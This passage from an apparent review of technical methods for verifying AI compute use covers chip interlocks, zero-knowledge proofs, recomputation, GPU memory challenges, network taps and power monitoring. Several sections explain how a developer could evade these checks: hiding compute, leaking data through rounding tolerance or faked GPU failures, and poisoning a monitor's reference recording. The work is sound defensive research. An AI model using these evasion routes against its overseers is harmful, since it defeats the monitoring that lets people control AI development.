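The main retrofit would replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. These cards already encrypt data and contain programmable processors, and Amazon makes its own for NVIDIA servers. A new card could act as the interlock without any change to the GPU. Petrie and Aarne outline an outside research programme, costing $10 million to $100 million, to develop the card, a tamper-evident enclosure, a way to log computations and software to check the logs. They estimate that deployment could follow in two to four years if integration proved straightforward.

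Retrofitting with the network card could happen sooner than building in an interlock, but it would provide weaker evidence because the card can monitor less. In NVIDIA's large racks, 72 GPUs exchange data over NVLink without using the card, so a job that fits in one rack could avoid most of the card's checks. The card could also read GPU memory directly, but an attacker might falsify what it reads, and NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks such access by outside devices. Cloud companies would also have to replace network systems they built themselves.

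Ansari also warns that routing everything through one processor could slow the chip down and creates a single point of failure. Ansari says published work hasn't addressed the slowdown, but Petrie and Aarne make rough estimates for encryption, the most computationally demanding part. They assume that encryption takes 75 operations per byte on an H100, which can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second.

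| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 billion | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 billion | 3% |
| GPU memory | 3 trillion | 11% |

These figures are a reason to place the interlock at the edge of the server, where there is less traffic. They don't include delays, which can matter more than total workload when thousands of chips wait for one another. In an easier version, existing circuits would do the encryption and the guarantee processor would only read samples of the data. To avoid a single point of failure, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different makers and following the majority when they disagree.

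Logs could become a bottleneck too. If each chip produces 10 kilobytes of records per second, 100,000 chips produce a gigabyte per second. No single device could store that much data for long, so the guarantee processors would have to share the analysis.

Petrie and colleagues answer the objection about lead time with a staged plan. Companies would start with existing confidential computing, a modified network card, locks, seals and cameras. Governments could then require these measures in sensitive data centres, which would reveal flaws while the stakes were lower. If states later wanted a treaty, they would use the imperfect system as a stopgap while they examined its design together, took sample devices apart and developed a replacement. In the short term, flexHEG's supporters would build on much of the same technology as those who favour commercial products. The two groups differ mainly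 over whether that technology could ever be enough for verification between rivals.

Chips already installed would remain a problem. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections and, where possible, a recall to add guarantee processors. They expect good coverage because a few large companies own most of these chips. The problem would also shrink as new chips are added. The total computing power of NVIDIA chips in use has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, and at that rate today's chips would provide only a tenth of the total in less than three years.

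But those chips could still train models as large as today's, and better algorithms would let them train more capable ones. Aarne and Petrie accept this because they aim to govern only the most advanced models, and expect developers with more computing power to stay ahead and help defend against what others build. They would probably exempt gaming GPUs for the same reason, while watching for anyone who bought enough to build a large cluster.

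## The case for mathematical proofs, and chips that speed them up

Commercial TEEs and purpose-built security chips both require the verifier to trust a key inside a chip. Anyone who extracts the key, or controls the factory that installed it, could sign false statements. Some researchers instead want the developer to prove mathematically that it performed the declared computation. The verifier checks the proof on its own computer, with a program it can read or even write itself. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that such a proof depends on cryptographic assumptions rather than on a chip vendor, and that anyone can check it.

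A proof also works the same way whichever chip produced it, so rival states could each use their own processors without having to trust the other's. The main drawback is that proving a computation takes far longer than doing it.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies its input *A* by its weights *B*, and the developer claims that the product is *C*. With semicolons between rows:

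*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *B* = [5 6; 7 8], *C* = [19 22; 43 50]

The obvious way to check *C* is to do the multiplication again. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a cheaper test in 1977. After the developer has stated *C*, the verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether:

*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

With *r* = (2, 5), *B* × *r* is (40, 54), and multiplying that by *A* gives (148, 336). *C* × *r* is also (148, 336), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, *C* × *r* would be (148, 341) and the claim would fail.

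For matrices with *n* rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes *n*³ small multiplications and Freivalds' check takes 3*n*². The check takes more multiplications in this example (12 against 8), but for *n* = 4,096 it takes about 50 million instead of 69 billion. A false *C* passes only if *r* cancels out the errors. If the verifier picks each number in *r* at random from 2 billion possibilities, the chance of this is at most 1 in 2 billion.

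### From one multiplication to a whole model

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to see the weights, which most developers want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this in four stages:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint, like a hash, but it also lets the developer prove the result of certain calculations on the weights without revealing them.
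2. The developer turns the model into arithmetic constraints. These are equations between whole numbers, in which only the remainder after division by a fixed prime counts. It then runs the model and records every intermediate value.
3. The developer proves that the recorded values satisfy the equations, usually working back layer by layer from the output to the prompt.
4. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the output.

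The third stage relies mainly on a method called sumcheck. Take the bottom-right entry of *C*, which is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. The developer draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line 3 + *x* gives 3 at *x* = 0 and 4 at *x* = 1, and the line 6 + 2*x* gives 6 and 8. It multiplies the two lines and sends the verifier the result:

*g*(*x*) = (3 + *x*)(6 + 2*x*) = 18 + 12*x* + 2*x*²

The verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50. It then picks a random *x*, say 10, and calculates *g*(10) = 338. The developer uses its commitments to prove that the lines have the values 13 and 26 at *x* = 10, and the verifier confirms that 13 × 26 = 338. A developer who claimed 51 would have to send a different quadratic, which could match the true one at at most two values of *x*. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

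In practice the developer derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far. The proof then needs no back-and-forth with the verifier, and anyone can check it later. The developer also uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals, which makes the proof zero-knowledge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a fast system that leaves out the masks. Solberg estimates that the system would leak secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, and so recommends it only for models whose weights are already public.

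The verifier still has to trust the checking program and confirm that the equations describe the right computation. Anthropic's proof system, FlashProve, has a machine-checked proof that its protocol is secure. According to Solberg, the programs that implement the protocol have only been through ordinary testing.

### Non-linear functions and rounding

Sumcheck works well for addition and multiplication, but a language model also uses functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. These functions involve exponentials and division, which take many equations to express. The usual solution is a public table of every valid input-output pair. The developer proves that each pair it used appears in the table.

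Proving the lookups for softmax can take longer than proving the matrix multiplications. Models apply softmax to a grid that compares each token with the others, so the number of lookups grows with the square of the text's length. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) tested models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 512 tokens. Softmax took 56% to 64% of the total proving time of 41 to 59 seconds, while multiplication by the weights took 4 to 6 seconds.

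Rounding is a different kind of problem. GPUs round floating-point numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. A GPU may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling.

The equations in a proof are exact, so most systems replace the model with a version that uses only integers. The integers must stay below the prime used in the proof's arithmetic. If the prime were 97, the number 100 would count as 3, and a dishonest developer could exploit this.

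The integer version behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, predicted the same next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and a set of maths problems. A company could accept differences this small, but it would have to serve the integer version to customers. Otherwise, the proof would cover a different computation from the one that produced their outputs.

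*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead lets a company serve its model in ordinary floating point and later proves a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding. At the default setting, a company could falsify just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, offer a theoretical alternative, with what they believe are the first efficient proofs in which the prover and verifier both compute approximately and the verifier still rejects any answer too far from the exact one.

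### The cost of proving an answer

Proving times have fallen quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days to compute the commitments. That estimate assumed a new proof and commitment for every token. Newer systems prove a whole text at once and reuse the commitment to the weights.

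| System | Model and parameters | Hardware | Tokens proved per second | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7-billion version) |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | — |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | One H100 | 111 | 18.8 MB | — |

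Xia and colleagues collected most of the figures for zkLLM and Attestable, and Solberg reports those for Sable and FlashProve. The figures aren't fully comparable. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time and by default proves only which token the model would choose next, whereas Sable proves every token of a reply, including the random choices. FlashProve's model also uses only 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token. Attestable, a start-up, labels its own figures as alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

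Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an integer model's computation on a text as to run that computation. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Counted per GPU, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a text as a conventional eight-GPU server takes to read it, according to Song. By comparison, confidential mode reduced an H100's throughput by 2.9% to 15.4% in tests that Song cites.

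Weaker checks are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof with a 7-billion-parameter model. In the paper's own method, the developer commits to all the intermediate values, which took 5.8 milliseconds, and the verifier then follows one random path back through the network, which took 12 milliseconds. This can catch a company that has swapped in a different model, but Allen and colleagues say that security against a developer that invents the whole record is an open problem.

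### The cost of proving a training run

Training is harder to prove than inference because each step also works backwards through the network and updates the weights, and a large run has many thousands of steps.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | Network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 s |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step | Image network with 10 million parameters | 882 s |
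| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | Language models with 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 s |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | Language models with 1.1–13 billion parameters | 41–131 s |

The zkDL figure comes from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), which also warns that such proofs reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret.

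VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $100 billion. A full run would probably cost more, because VeriLoRA covers a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate of about 500,000 times, which would bring the cost to $50 trillion.

Liang and colleagues avoid this work by proving only the finished model's test score, not how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the final weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tune the model to the test. It then proves the model's score on those texts, and the work this takes doesn't depend on the length of training. But the score doesn't show how much computing or which data went into the model. Liang and colleagues also estimated the proof times by adding up separate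 benchmarks on artificial numbers, rather than timing a complete proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose sampling the run. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure in advance, and would publish hashes of intermediate results as training progressed. The auditor would pick steps at random. The developer would run those steps again and prove that randomly chosen values in them were correct. If at least 1% of the values were wrong, a test of 4,605 would miss the problem with this probability:

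0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The proof would check the GPU's actual floating-point operations, using about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. That would take too much computation for a whole run but not for a sample. The proof would also keep the model's architecture private.

The three researchers estimate that this design, which has not yet been built, would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mainly because the GPUs would have to produce exactly repeatable results. They think a proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips. They list 13 unsolved problems and consider proving the backward pass the riskiest. Ansari also counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms for a treaty.

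### Homomorphic encryption hides the data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it can't read. A customer encrypts a prompt, the company runs the model on the encrypted prompt, and only the customer can decrypt the answer.

A toy version handles addition, using only remainders after division by 97. The customer hides 5 and 8 by adding the secret numbers 40 and 60. The company receives 45 and 68 and adds them to get 113, which leaves a remainder of 16. The customer subtracts both secret numbers from 16 to get −84, then adds 97 to get the answer, 13. Real schemes use much more complex encryption and also support multiplication.

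The result is private, but the customer can't be sure which computation the company ran. If the company adds 1 to the encrypted sum, the customer decrypts 14 and can't tell that anything changed. Similarly, a company could run a cheaper model on an encrypted prompt and return a valid encrypted answer. These substitutions are possible because the scheme has to let the company change encrypted data.

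Encryption could still help a verifier, for example by hiding test questions so that the developer can't recognise a test and respond with a safer model. The verifier would need separate evidence that the declared model had answered. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds checks for this to homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, in which several computers work on data that none of them can read alone. The checks add little overhead, but both privacy methods add a lot.

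### Faster hardware

Most of the fastest proof systems for language models run on GPUs, which aren't ideal for the job. AI chips are best at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. Sable uses 31-bit numbers, which GPUs handle more easily. Xia and colleagues compared an A100 with a server CPU on the basic operations of a proof. The GPU was at least 1.7 times as fast, and its advantage varied by three orders of magnitude. Some of the CPU programs used only one core, which exaggerates the GPU's advantage.

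Engineers have also designed dedicated proof chips, mainly to speed up two operations: combining millions of points on an elliptic curve into a commitment, and converting polynomials from one form to another. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 accelerators, including GPU designs. Only three had been tried on machine learning, all with convolutional networks (used mostly for images), so none of the 20 has a measured speedup for a language model.

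Speeding up one operation may also do little to speed up the whole proof. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens, using the commitments to prove individual values took 26.1% of the time. A chip that made this step instantaneous would speed up the proof by a factor of only 1 ÷ (1 − 0.261) = 1.35. Memory can be a stricter limit than speed. A step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 gigabytes of memory, so it didn't fit on a 40-gigabyte A100, but it finished in 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte version.

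Dedicated hardware for homomorphic encryption has advanced further. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded several designs, including Intel's Heracles, through its DPRIVE programme. According to daily.dev's *Intel's Heracles chip speeds up FHE computing*, Heracles has 64 cores and 48 gigabytes of fast memory, and runs homomorphic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as an Intel Xeon server CPU. In a demonstration, it checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, while the Xeon took 15 milliseconds. At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes on Heracles and 17 days on the Xeon.

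In these comparisons the Xeon was also working on encrypted data. The same work is much faster on ordinary data because, as The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* explains, encrypted numbers are very large. If encryption made a task a million times slower on a CPU, a 5,000-fold speedup would leave it 200 times slower than the unencrypted task on that CPU. AI companies use GPUs, which are faster still. Checking a ballot is a tiny task compared with running a language model. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls Heracles a proof of concept and not yet a useful accelerator.

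### The slowdown that remains

The results for Sable and FlashProve suggest that proving every answer from a frontier model would take roughly 50 to 100 times as much computing as producing it. Proving would have to become another 500 to 1,000 times more efficient to add only 10% to the computing needed to produce an answer. Splitting the work among more machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing required. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proves each layer separately so that many processors can work at once.

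This estimate is for fairly short texts. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds to prove a single text of the same total length. If the trend continued, each token in a 131,072-token text would take about seven times as long to prove as one in a 4,096-token text. Running the model also takes more computation per token on longer texts, so the slowdown from proving would probably grow less than sevenfold.

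Song suggests that a company could prove only a random 1% of its answers, to keep the extra computing below what it uses to serve them. The company would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the auditor had picked. If it cheated on 1,000 answers, the chance that the sample missed them all would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Sampling would make proofs practical for some high-stakes services now. For training, a slowdown of 1,000 times or more rules out proving a whole frontier run, so any workable scheme would have to rely on sampling.

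### Work that no proof mentions

Like attestations, even free and instant proofs would cover only the work that a developer chose to submit, so they couldn't show that the developer had submitted all of it. Song explains that a proof shows the developer has a valid record of a computation, but not which GPU performed it.

The proven work may also take less computation than it appears to. Song cites research on "hollow" models, which have a large public architecture but secret weights made up mostly of zeros or simple patterns. The company can truthfully prove that its answers came from those weights, even though producing the answers took little computation. It could then claim that the hollow model kept its GPUs busy and use the spare capacity for something else.

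A developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor install a device on the cables between servers to hash the traffic. The developer's proofs would have to match those hashes. The device wouldn't capture traffic between GPUs in the same server, and it couldn't detect undeclared clusters.

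## The case for checking a data centre from outside the chip

An attestation or a proof covers only the job it describes, so a developer could run another job on undeclared chips or in a second virtual machine. Suppose a rule limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer hides 1% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

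Hiding 10% would cut the time to 12 days. A hidden 1% would need 290 days if its GPUs ran at only 40% of full speed. The size of the limit matters more, since the hidden 1% would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP even at full speed. A verifier therefore has to account for nearly all of a data centre's computing to enforce a strict limit, but can accept larger errors if the limit is loose.

Baker and colleagues see a basic problem with relying on the AI chip for verification, because the same chip runs the work and produces the evidence about it. Chip makers tend to put speed ahead of security, and nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors could instead buy separate devices from suppliers they trust and add them to existing data centres. These devices observe the chips' work only indirectly,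 so their results are less precise.

In most plans of this kind, the verifier repeats a sample of the declared work to confirm that it happened as described. The verifier also measures activity in the data centre to see whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

### Repeating a sample of the work

Recomputation was first proposed for training. In 2021 Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning. As Ansari describes it, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. The verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training up to the next save and compares the results. The intermediate weights depend on random choices made during training, so they should be hard to invent without doing the training.

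Shavit adapted the idea for regulators in 2023. In this scheme, firmware on each chip would regularly hash the weights and store the hashes or send them to the verifier. Inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's training transcript, its record of how it produced the model. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient for this and suggested rerunning the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Later proposals get the hashes from devices on the network cables instead of relying on the AI chip's firmware.

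The verifier can check a small sample because a developer that cheats often is likely to be caught. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50, which takes about 5% of the original computing. If 10% of the segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If only one segment is false, the chance is 5%.

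The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that if 0.1% of a company's inference records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting at least one. For texts of 6,000 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, those checks would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. One GPU running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could do that in about an hour.

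Baker and colleagues warn that a developer that never did the full training might construct data and code that pass a partial rerun. Researchers have proposed extra tests for such forgeries, but the problem remains open. Rerunning also can't find a job that left no record. But it can show how much computing a declared job needs, which makes it harder for a developer to overstate that amount to hide another job.

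### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Rounding complicates reruns as well as proofs, because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of the same calculation producing 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that even on a single GPU, the software changes the order of addition with the batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles together.

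Language models also choose their words partly at random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) separates this deliberate randomness from unwanted rounding differences. If the developer records the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, the verifier can reproduce the random choices, so only the rounding differences remain.

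One solution is to allow for small differences. *DiFR* gives a trusted copy of the model the same seed and compares its predictions with each token that the company produced. The tokens nearly always match if the company is honest, but more of them differ if it secretly used weights compressed to 4 bits. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished compressed models from uncompressed ones with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The company doesn't need to store anything extra, because the output tokens serve as the evidence.

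But a dishonest developer can use the permitted differences to hide data. From Rinberg and colleagues' results, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape notice. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

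At that rate, a developer could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that the developer controls every output and the cluster runs only inference.

Cankaya wants to remove the tolerance altogether. In tests with two common inference programs, repeated runs gave identical results as long as the GPU model and software setup stayed the same, even on different physical cards. The exceptions involved a few programs for models with compressed integer weights, which add numbers in whatever order they happen to arrive. For all other cases, the developer would need to record five things:

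- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The verifier could then repeat the work on the same type of GPU or imitate that GPU's rounding on ordinary processors. Cankaya built a program that imitates the rounding for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. At 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million values checked in one of the model's attention blocks.

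Estimates of the computing power needed for imitation vary. Cankaya estimates that three server CPUs could handle the arithmetic for 3,200 checks a day, and that copying the rounding would take at least ten times as much computing power. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead of emulating an AI chip at around 10,000 times, which would limit it to very small tests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Cankaya's program copies only the rounding, not the whole chip.

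Exact results could also expose hidden work. If a company reports a batch of four requests but secretly adds a fifth, the rounding in the other four may change. But in Cankaya's own tests, batches of four and five sometimes gave the same result, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some developers now use software that gives the same result for every batch size, which makes reruns easier but means that an extra request no longer changes the rounding.

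The experiments covered only inference. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya reports that leading developers already prefer them.

### Memory and timing challenges

A developer might also claim that a busy GPU is idle. The verifier can test this by giving the GPU a task it can finish on time only if it has enough free capacity. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tested four such tasks on NVIDIA's T4 and H100, assuming that the verifier trusts neither the server nor the GPU.

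| Task | Part of the GPU it occupies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzles | General-purpose cores and memory | On a T4, a 9 GB language model delayed the answers more than a 2 GB model |
| Long chains of squaring | General-purpose cores | Solving times varied much less than for hash puzzles |
| Multiplying matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Tensor cores, which do most AI arithmetic | On an H100, larger language models caused longer delays |
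| Reading a 60 GB block of random data | Memory | On an H100, moving the block out of GPU memory added more than 350 milliseconds |

The memory challenge works as follows:

1. The verifier fills 60 GB of the GPU's memory with random data, which the operator can't compress.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a set of nonces. In the experiment, the wait was up to two minutes.
3. The GPU combines the nonces with the stored data and returns a hash.
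4. The verifier checks both the hash and the time the GPU took.

If the operator has moved the block of data to the server's main memory to make room for a hidden model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe link. The resulting delay was easy to see in 550 tests. When the researchers loaded a 72-billion-parameter model beside the block, part of the block no longer fitted in GPU memory and the answers slowed down.

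The other three tasks ran continuously, used noticeable extra power and slowed legitimate work. The memory challenge had little effect on speed or power, but it took up most of the H100's memory. It is therefore better suited to GPUs that a developer declares idle than to those serving a large model.

Monfared and colleagues didn't set a pass mark or measure how often honest operators would fail. Their method also allows another GPU of the same model to answer in place of the one being challenged. This matters less if the verifier challenges every supposedly idle GPU at once, because each answer would still tie up one GPU's memory. But the developer could still run a small job on the GPU's arithmetic units if it fits in the remaining memory.

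### Taps on the network

If a developer trains a secret model, it usually needs to get the weights or outputs out of the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world. It would keep a tamper-proof record of the traffic without showing the contents to the verifier:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using random numbers that neither side controls.
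2. It releases packets on a fixed schedule, so their timing can't carry a message either.
3. A processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes. The developer sends the matching data to a secure cluster, which repeats the work and compares the results.

To create the random numbers, the developer and the verifier each commit to a number before seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. If the developer chose 1011 and the verifier chose 0110, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other chooses at random.

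This design does not need a processor that both sides trust. Optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can monitor the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it. The developer can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them.

A developer could still leak some information by pretending that GPUs had failed and encoding data in the timing of the failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to have about 96 real failures a day. If each failure carried 13 bits, the developer could send about 1,250 bits a day, or roughly 156 characters of text. That is far too little for a model's weights but enough for a short answer from a secret experiment. Data hidden in the model's outputs are a much larger problem unless the verifier can reproduce the outputs exactly.

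The design also assumes that the developer has no other way to send data out of the building, such as a concealed radio, and it doesn't stop the developer from sending secret instructions in. Nobody has built it. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while one typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. The researchers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

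Taps between servers or chips could reveal hidden work more directly because they would capture the data that chips exchange during a computation. Baker and colleagues point out that capturing all of this traffic would require changes to advanced networking hardware, some of which shares a package with the AI chip. The taps would also need unencrypted data or the decryption keys, so confidential computing can make this inspection harder. On Blackwell GPUs, for example, NVLink encryption would make a tap useless unless the developer shared the keys.

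### Power and electric current

A power meter can register undeclared work, but the energy per operation varies. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for 16-bit arithmetic on an A100, mostly depending on the numbers being multiplied. A developer could do its declared work as cheaply as possible, let the verifier assume the highest cost and spend the difference on hidden work. The energy limit on hidden work is:

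hidden operations ≤ [(*r*ₕᵢ − *r*ₗₒ) × declared operations + Δ*E*] ÷ *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ

Here *r*ₕᵢ and *r*ₗₒ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, Δ*E* is the uncertainty in the energy used for everything else, and *r*ₕᵢddₑₙ is the lowest energy per hidden operation.

An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Suppose the declared work uses 42% of this, or 131 trillion. In one second, the uncertainty about its cost is worth 1.09 × 131 = 143 joules, and the uncertainty about idle power adds 41. Hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic can cost as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation:

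184 joules ÷ 0.51 picojoules ≈ 361 trillion hidden operations

The chip also has enough time for them, because it does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit and is free for 58% of the second. The hidden work comes to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. This is the worst case, and a real developer might not be able to achieve all the favourable conditions at once. A schedule the researchers designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide work equal to at least 0.41 times that capacity. Under the strictest extra conditions, which included rerunning the declared work under the same operating conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times capacity.

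These ratios give an estimate of what a power meter could miss in the example of 10,000 GPUs, if each 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP and the A100 results hold for newer chips.

| Evidence | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter, worst case | 116% | 1 day |
| Power meter, tested schedule | At least 41% | At most 2.8 days |
| Power meter with the strictest extra conditions | Up to 5.9% | At least 20 days |

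So even the best case allows almost six times as much hidden work as the original 1%. Measuring total power use works better for enforcing high limits than low ones.

Moment-to-moment changes in power use may be more useful than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a power cable of an H200 and measured the current about 200,000 times per second. A program learned the patterns of current during inference and idle time, with no examples of training, and raised an alarm whenever the current didn't match them.

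The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it found all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson contrasts this with two earlier 2026 studies, whose programs learned from examples of both training and inference. Their accuracy was 97% and 98% in ordinary tests, but detection fell as low as 43% for a disguise that wasn't among those examples.

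The method depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm level so that 95% of the recording fell below it. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of this recording raised the level enough that the system missed every period of one kind of hidden training. The verifier would get no warning, because the system still detected ordinary training and raised no false alarms. To prevent this, the verifier must ensure that no training takes place during the recording. Baker and colleagues suggest recording on the verifier's own hardware, but the patterns would then have to match those of the developer's chips.

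Kimpson's results come from one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to adapt the training to fool the detector. A large service with thousands of GPUs and constantly changing traffic would be harder to monitor. The experiment still suggests that a cheap sensor can provide much more information than an electricity meter.

### Secure hardware outside the AI chip

These methods don't rely on a secret key in the AI chip, but they still benefit from cryptographic hardware elsewhere. The network gateway needs a processor to hash traffic as it passes, which commits the developer to its records before the verifier chooses which ones to check.

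Sensors could sign their readings in a similar way. If a meter sent unsigned readings through the developer's network, the developer could edit them or replay readings from a day of low activity. A sealed meter could use an internal key to sign each reading along with a running count, so that the verifier would notice changes, repeats and gaps. A meter is much simpler than a GPU and doesn't need the latest manufacturing technology, so both sides could examine its whole design. They would also need to inspect the meter's position, because a signature can't show whether the developer has rerouted the power cable.

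Confidential computing could be most useful on the cluster that repeats the work. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and guard the computers while the developer controls what leaves the room. A TEE would add protection by letting the verifier run tests on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Attacks that require physical access are less of a threat on a small, jointly guarded cluster than in a data centre that the developer controls.

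Rerunning the developer's work on another cluster doesn't completely remove the need to trust the AI chip. If both use the same model of GPU, a hidden flaw could affect both the original work and the rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest porting some of the code to other hardware and checking that the results approximately match.

The developer also has reason to distrust the inspection devices, which could contain spying or sabotage functions. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides examine, with scans of the finished devices and strict limits on what they can transmit. Using one sensor for each AI chip would mean making and installing millions of devices, while using one per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

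### Undeclared sites and layers of evidence

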